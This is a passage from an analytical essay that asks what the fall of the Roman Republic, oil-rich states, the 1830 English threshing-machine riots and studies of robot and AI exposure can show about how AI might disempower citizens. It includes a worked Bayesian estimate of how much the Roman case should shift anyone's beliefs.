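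Italy is therefore evidence against the view that rulers quickly start treating people much worse once they no longer need them. Diocletian did not need the Italians' consent when he finally taxed them, so their situation resembles the milder outcome that Kulveit et al. describe, in which life remains comfortable but depends on decisions that most people cannot influence.

A more important difference from the AI scenarios is that when Italians lost leverage, other people gained it. Provincials paid the taxes, and men from the Danube and the Rhine filled the legions and eventually made their own commanders emperors. The state always needed people to fund and defend it. If AI systems did the work and the fighting, the leverage that citizens lost might not pass to any other group of people.

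### Fewer revolts and less restraint

The Republic needed poor citizens as soldiers until its end, and ambitious men overthrew it partly by buying their help. Automated forces could not mutiny over pay, and a rival could not win them over with a bigger bonus. That removes one of the ways the Republic fell, so a society that automates its army has no particular reason to expect a century of civil wars like Rome's.

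A government with automated forces would have no soldiers to insist on a truce, as Roman veterans did in 40 BC, and no officers to refuse an order. This could make it both harder to overthrow and more dangerous to live under. A long period of calm would then be weak evidence that citizens still had any power, since they might be quiet only because they could not revolt.

An automated army would not guarantee political calm. Sulla had to persuade six legions to march on Rome, but someone who had secretly programmed an automated army to obey them, or stolen control of it, might not need to persuade anyone. How likely this is depends on how many people must approve an order and whether outsiders can inspect the systems, and Roman history is no guide to either.

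### Voters who do not work

The most obvious reply to these fears is that modern citizens can vote whether or not the state needs them for anything else. An unemployed person's vote also counts as much as a billionaire's, whereas in Rome the votes of the poor counted for much less than those of the rich. To win elections, parties would have to offer something to people who had lost their jobs to AI, and if those people were a majority, they could vote to tax the owners of the AI.

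Pensioners can keep a hold on the state even though most no longer earn wages and few could serve in an army. Governments are reluctant to cut their incomes. Since 2011 Britain has promised to raise the state pension each year by the highest of wage growth, price rises and 2.5 per cent, and has suspended part of that promise only once. Older people are also more likely to vote. In the 2020 American presidential election, 76 per cent of citizens aged 65 to 74 voted, compared with 51 per cent of those aged 18 to 24, according to the Census Bureau.

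But pensioners have advantages that permanently unemployed people might lack. Many own homes and have savings, and younger workers support pensions because they have parents and expect to grow old themselves. Above all, human officials count the votes, and human police and soldiers would have to enforce any decision to ignore the result. Pensioners are good evidence that people can keep political power without working, as long as the state as a whole still depends on people. The Roman assemblies lost their power when one man controlled the army, although no law had taken away the citizens' right to vote.

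### What oil states show

The evidence from oil is also more mixed than the phrase "resource curse" suggests. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, point out that the United States and Canada remained democratic while resource wealth helped them industrialise, and that oil arguably paid for decades of democracy in Venezuela. They suggest that the political curse may exist only in some places, or only since the price rises of the 1970s. Frankel (2026), in *Is the US Falling Victim to the Resource Curse*, finds that the experience of the United States, Australia, Chile and Norway does not support the fear that oil and gas must crowd out manufacturing. But this finding concerns economic growth, which can continue while citizens lose influence over the state.

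Drago and Laine themselves discuss some of the best counterexamples. They cite Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. Norway was a stable democracy with an honest civil service before it found oil, and it has saved more than $300,000 per inhabitant from the proceeds. On this evidence, the condition of a country's institutions when the money arrives matters more than the money, which would be encouraging for established democracies.

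Autocracies also differ from one another. Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea each had a little over $8,000 a year in resource income per person, so neither government needed its people's taxes. A single autocrat had ruled each country since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, there were still 109 infant deaths per thousand births in 2010. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who made the comparison, argue that oil-rich rulers spend on welfare when they face a credible threat of revolt, as Oman's did.

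Drago and Laine reply that rulers who give way to a threat can go back on their concessions, and that surveillance and cheap armed drones could remove the threat. Their first point applies to every autocracy, with or without AI. The second is more worrying, because every oil state so far has needed human soldiers and police. Norway and Oman are therefore evidence only about governments that no longer need taxes but still need people to enforce their orders.

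## How much one disputed case can show about AI

The Roman Republic fell only once, and historians disagree about why, whereas researchers who study oil states can compare dozens of countries. How much anyone can learn about AI from Rome depends partly on which part of its history they use. Several of the best-known comparisons between slaves and machines would hold even if slaves had not replaced Italian farmers.

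### Writers who compare slaves with machines

In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, which he revised in 1954, Norbert Wiener called the automatic machine "the precise economic equivalent of slave labor", whether or not it has feelings, and wrote that anyone who competes with slave labour must accept its conditions. He expected automatic factories to spread within ten to twenty years, and thought they would cause so much unemployment that the depression of the 1930s would "seem a pleasant joke". The passage does not mention Rome, and its argument about wages does not depend on what happened to Italian farms.

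Wiener's forecast was wrong for its own time. American unemployment stayed below 8 per cent for the next twenty years, compared with about 25 per cent in 1933. His wage argument applies only to work that a machine can do, and he expected corner shops, garages and much farm work to be unaffected. AI systems can do far more kinds of work than the machines of the 1950s, so the argument applies more widely now than when he made it.

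Gupta's essay describes how Romans handed over thinking, political and military work to other people, which Gupta treats as an early case of gradual disempowerment. Gupta mostly approves of how they delegated thinking work, though. Greeks, many of them slaves or former slaves, served as Rome's doctors, tutors, secretaries and accountants. Gupta thinks this suited the Romans because they kept the law, the army, the magistracies and the Senate for themselves. Emperors could also get rid of Greeks who became too powerful. Narcissus and Pallas, former slaves who grew rich and powerful as administrators under Claudius, both died this way. The harm came later, when the Latin-speaking West forgot Greek and copyists skipped passages they could not read. Gupta concludes that delegating thought is safe as long as the people who delegate it could still do the work themselves.

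Most of this happened under the emperors, and none of it depends on displaced farmers. Some of the evidence is weak. Gupta cites DNA from 48 people who lived around Rome in the imperial period, only two of whom had the ancestry typical of the area's earlier inhabitants. That is good evidence of migration, but DNA cannot show what these people did for a living. The comparison with AI is also incomplete, because an emperor could execute a secretary knowing that somebody else could take over the job, whereas a government that relied on AI might have no replacement.

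The classicist Jacqueline Arthur-Montagne describes crueller thinking aids in *Slaves and Other “Artificial Intelligences”*. Herodes Atticus, a senator of the second century AD, had a son who could not learn the alphabet, so he raised 24 slave boys alongside his son and named each one after a letter. Calvisius Sabinus, a rich man whom the philosopher Seneca mocked, owned slaves who had memorised the Greek poets and supplied him with lines at dinner parties. Sabinus insisted that he knew whatever anyone in his household knew. Arthur-Montagne argues that people who rely on such aids learn nothing themselves, and that intelligence which seems effortless to its user depends on somebody else's hidden labour. The stories do not depend on the displacement thesis, but they are weak evidence about ordinary Roman households, because Seneca and other ancient writers recorded these men for being extraordinary.

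One warning to modern democracies does depend on the disputed case. In *Institutional Strength and Middleclass in Antiquity and Modern World*, Amunátegui Perelló, a professor of Roman law, argues that smallholders were the middle class that held the Republic together and that their ruin led to its fall. He fears that democracies with struggling middle classes could fall too. He puts much of the blame on cheap grain from outside Italy, and he quotes Tiberius Gracchus's speech about the wild beasts as if it were a fair description of the countryside.

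To estimate the size of this middle class, he starts with the 25 legions that Rome raised in some years of Hannibal's war. At 5,000 men each, that is 125,000 men with enough property to serve, or about half a million people with their families. He divides this by a citizen population of 800,000 to 960,000 and gets 52 to 62 per cent. But many legions were below full strength, and Rome was desperate enough to enlist 8,000 slaves after its defeat at Cannae in 216 BC. Even an exact figure would describe only the years of the war. Proving a decline would require a second figure from around 133 BC, which neither the census nor the field surveys can provide.

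### The objection to treating slaves as a technology

Varro, in his farming handbook, reports a division of farm equipment into three kinds: silent things such as carts, animals such as oxen, and equipment that can talk, meaning slaves. Describing Roman slavery as a labour-saving technology adopts the owners' view. The displacement thesis encourages this view by treating the free farmer's loss as the social problem and the slave as its cause. Scheidel estimates that 3 to 4 million slaves were imported, many times the fall of about 400,000 that de Ligt estimates for the free rural population. The enslaved people lost their homes, families and freedom, so an account of who suffered from the change has to start with them.

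Wiener saw part of this. In an earlier passage, reprinted in Radical Notes' *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics*, he wrote that mechanical slaves would have most of the economic properties of human slaves without "the direct demoralizing effects of human cruelty".

Folbre makes a different moral argument. She fears that societies will judge people who lose their work to AI as Cato judged slaves, by whether they produce more than they cost to keep. She wants governments to count care as work and to share the gains from automation, perhaps through a universal basic income. Her argument doesn't depend on displaced farmers. She does exaggerate Cato's advice, though, when she writes that he wanted unsaleable slaves liquidated. His handbook only tells owners to sell old and sickly slaves, along with old oxen and worn-out tools.

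The comparison can also be factually misleading, because slaves, unlike carts and threshing machines, ran away, revolted and saved money to buy their freedom. The wage arithmetic still holds, since a landowner's costs were the same whatever he thought of the people he bought. But it is wrong to describe Roman slavery as an early experiment in automation whose main victims were free farmers.

### Why one collapse is weak evidence

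People who search history for a warning usually start with a state that failed. This biases the answer because anything common in a failed state can look like the reason it failed. A fair test of whether displacement endangers republics would also include republics that survived it and republics that fell without it.

Classical Athens counts against the view that mass slavery is enough to destroy a constitution. According to Guthmann, slaves made up at least half of its workforce in the fourth century BC. Yet its democracy lasted, with two short interruptions, from about 508 BC until Macedon defeated the city in 322. Nobody has shown that these slaves pushed Athenian farmers off their land, so Athens is better evidence about the effects of slavery than about those of displacement.

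In Rome, the likely causes of the Republic's fall also grew at the same time. Between 200 and 50 BC, slaves became more numerous, senators became richer, the capital grew and generals held commands for longer. Researchers could separate the effects of these causes if they could compare several republics where the causes grew at different speeds, but Rome is a single case.

With so many proposed causes, it is possible to find some support for almost any explanation. The German historian Alexander Demandt collected 210 proposed reasons for the fall of the Roman Empire, a different event from the fall of the Republic. His list, reproduced in the University of Washington's *210 Reasons for decline of Roman Empire*, includes agrarian slavery, the destruction of the peasantry and gout, as well as opposites: centralisation and decentralisation, militarism and pacifism.

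The surviving evidence is also uneven. In a November 2026 essay, Devereaux points out that far more of it comes from the decades after Sulla's reforms than from any earlier period, so people mistake the politics of Cicero's day for how the Republic had always worked. Like Flower, he treats Sulla's constitution as a largely new system, and he blames its failure within about thirty years on poor design. If he is right, some lessons people draw from the late Republic are about one badly designed constitution.

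### How far should Rome change anyone's mind?

To see how much these doubts matter, suppose someone starts out thinking there is an even chance that mass displacement of workers endangers republics. They are certain that slaves displaced Roman farmers on a large scale, and they think the Republic had a 60 per cent chance of falling if displacement is dangerous and a 20 per cent chance if it is harmless. Because the fall was three times as likely if displacement is dangerous, their odds rise from even to 3 to 1, and they should now be 75 per cent confident that it is dangerous.

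Now suppose there is only a 30 per cent chance that the displacement happened. If it did not happen, the fall of the Republic is no evidence about the danger, and its probability is 20 per cent either way. The chance of the fall if displacement is dangerous is then 0.3 × 60 + 0.7 × 20, or 32 per cent, against 20 per cent if it is harmless. The ratio is 1.6, and confidence rises only to about 62 per cent. In general,

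*ratio = p × R + (1 − p),*

where *p* is the chance that the displacement happened and *R* is the ratio for someone who is certain that it did. With *R* fixed at 3, changing *p* gives these results:

| Chance that the displacement happened | Ratio | Confidence, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.2 | 55% |
| 30% | 1.6 | 62% |
| 60% | 2.2 | 69% |
| 100% | 3.0 | 75% |

All these inputs are invented, and the result depends on the starting point. Someone who began at 10 per cent would rise only to about 15 per cent with a ratio of 1.6. The calculation also assumes that displacement happened either everywhere or nowhere, although it probably happened in some districts and not others.

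A less obvious assumption is that the estimate of *p* comes from evidence other than the fall of the Republic. Historians who believe in the displacement partly because it would explain the crisis have already used the crisis as evidence, which is the circularity Rathbone complained about.

The factor of three is probably too high for a case that people chose because it ended in collapse. Someone looking for a fallen republic would have found one whether or not displacement is dangerous. If *R* is 1.5, a 30 per cent chance of displacement gives a ratio of 1.15 and raises confidence only from 50 to 53 per cent.

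What is true of slaves may also not be true of AI. Suppose there is an even chance that whatever is true of displacement by slaves is also true of displacement by AI, and that otherwise Rome is irrelevant. Confidence about AI is then 56 per cent, halfway between 50 and 62. Under these assumptions, Rome is a reason to take the danger slightly more seriously, but most of the case for worrying about AI has to come from elsewhere.

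### Threshing machines and the English riots

England in the 1830s is a much better test, because researchers can compare thousands of parishes. Farm labourers there earned up to half of their winter income by beating grain from its husks by hand. A horse-powered threshing machine made each worker about five times as productive. In the "Captain Swing" riots, which began in August 1830, labourers and village craftsmen burned property, broke machines and attacked officials in more than 3,000 incidents across 45 counties.

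In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) used newspaper advertisements and farming surveys to identify which of 9,674 parishes had machines before the riots. Riots broke out in 26.1 per cent of the parishes with a recorded machine and 13.6 per cent of those without one.

That difference alone does not prove that the machines caused riots. Farmers might have avoided buying them where they expected trouble, which would hide part of the effect, or something else could have encouraged both machines and riots. Caprettini and Voth therefore compared parishes with different soils. Early machines were profitable only for wheat, which English farmers preferred to grow on lighter ground, so parishes with heavy clay had fewer machines for reasons unrelated to how likely labourers were to riot. Those parishes also had fewer riots in 1830–32, although they had been no calmer in earlier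 decades. From this comparison, Caprettini and Voth estimate that each extra recorded machine led to 6.4 to 6.6 more riots.

The evidence that threshing machines caused riots is strong, but the estimate of 6.5 riots per machine is probably too high. The average parish had 0.062 recorded machines and 0.31 riots. At 6.5 riots each, those machines would have caused 0.40 riots, more than there were from all causes. The margin of error is also wide, with a lower end of about three riots per machine. And the records missed most machines. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but newspapers had advertised one in only 36 of them. If the records missed machines everywhere at that rate, there were about nine machines for each one recorded, and each led to about 0.7 riots.

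Local conditions also mattered. The link between machines and riots was about three times as strong in parishes farther from manufacturing towns, where labourers had fewer other jobs. It was also stronger where landowners had enclosed the common land. Caprettini and Voth treat these two results as suggestive, because they could not use the soil method for them. Voth told the American Economic Association that the riots were a little like a wildfire, which needs a dry forest as well as a match. Romans who lost their land also had other options, including the capital, the army and the provinces, which may have limited rural unrest.

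The English government put down the riots with troops, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences. But Parliament extended the vote in 1832. Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck, whose research Caprettini and Voth cite, link that reform to the threat of revolution from the riots. The new voters were mostly middle-class men, and farm labourers did not get the vote for another half-century. Still, violence by displaced workers came before a wider franchise in England, whereas according to the displacement thesis, similar anger led to the loss of self-government in Rome.

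### Industrial robots and votes

Factory robots have had milder political effects. Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021), in *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, studied voters in 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015. They measured each person's exposure to robots by estimating which jobs a similar person would have held before automation, how easily machines could do those jobs, and how fast the country was adopting robots. They did not rely on current jobs because a worker who had already lost a factory job to a robot might now be driving a van. More exposed people were more likely to support the radical right, even after the researchers allowed for hostility to immigrants, fear of losing status and the effects of globalisation.

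A country's politics might also affect how many robots its firms buy. Anelli and his co-authors dealt with this in a 2019 version of the work by using the pace of robot adoption in other countries, which one country's voters can hardly influence. They found that people more exposed to robot adoption were also less satisfied with democracy and felt less able to influence politics.

In a 2018 study of the 2016 American presidential election, Carl Benedikt Frey, Thor Berger and Chinchih Chen estimated that Donald Trump would have lost Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, and with them the election, if exposure to robots had not grown in the preceding years. He won each state by less than one percentage point, so even a small effect on votes could have changed who became president.

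Robots did not determine how the voters reacted. Stanig suspects that people turned to the right partly because labour unions had declined, according to PsyPost's *Exposure to automation boosts support for the radical right, study finds*. Colantone told Bocconi University that firms which adopt robots tend to be successful, so they produce wealth that governments could use to help people who lose out. A vote for a radical party is also far less serious than the collapse of a constitution, since such parties can lose the next election.

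### AI and political attitudes

Studies from 2025 and 2026 disagree on the direction of AI's political effect. *The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that western Europeans in jobs exposed to AI were less likely to support redistribution, the left or the populist right, and more likely to support the mainstream right. Its explanation is that many of these workers expect AI to raise their pay. *How does AI automation impact workers' political behaviour?* found that in 26 European countries, exposure to AI was associated with more support for the radical right.

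The two studies may disagree because they define exposure differently. The second compares the tasks in each occupation with what AI patents describe, so an occupation can score highly whether AI helps its workers or replaces them. Exposed workers also had different politics to begin with. Bloom and Makridis (2026), in *The Politics of AI*, report that 27.8 per cent of Democrats in the United States used AI at work at least weekly in late 2025, compared with 22.5 per cent of Republicans, and that Democrats tend to hold the more exposed jobs. A simple comparison of exposed and unexposed workers would therefore include party differences that AI did not cause.

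Experiments avoid that problem. *Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy and political engagement* (2026) describes two, one in Britain and one in the United States, each with about 1,200 people. Participants who read that AI replaces workers reported less trust in democracy and less willingness to take part in political decisions about AI than those who read that it creates jobs. A survey of 37,079 people in 38 European countries showed a similar pattern. Withdrawing from politics is a different danger from the crowds that followed the Gracchi, and is closer to the gradual loss of influence that Gupta describes.

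Another experiment found a weaker reaction. Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang showed people forecasts of when transformative AI would arrive, with dates ranging from 2026 to 2060. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that earlier dates made them slightly more worried but did not significantly change their views on government safety nets. People may react differently once they or their neighbours have lost work.

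Politicians on either the left or the right could still turn such worries into votes. Borwein, Magistro and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, surveyed about 6,000 Americans and Canadians in November 2023. The largest group, 37.5 per cent, expected AI to replace workers' skills and benefit only companies. They were keener than people with a more favourable view of AI to tax and regulate it and to reduce immigration. They were also more likely to have voted for Trump in the United States and for the left-wing New Democrats in Canada. They cast those votes in 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so beliefs about AI are unlikely to have caused them.

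### What two centuries of Roman history add

All the modern evidence covers short periods. The robot study spans sixteen years, and the experiments measure opinions soon after people read a text. None of the countries lost its constitution during the research, so the researchers could only study riots, votes and attitudes.

A sixteen-year study of Rome from 133 to 117 BC would have recorded the violent deaths of both Gracchi and thousands of their supporters, but also consuls who took office every year and assemblies that still passed laws. It could reasonably have concluded that the Republic had survived the crisis. It would have taken a much longer study to show that the Senate's emergency decree of 121 BC became a precedent, which senators used again in 100 and 49.
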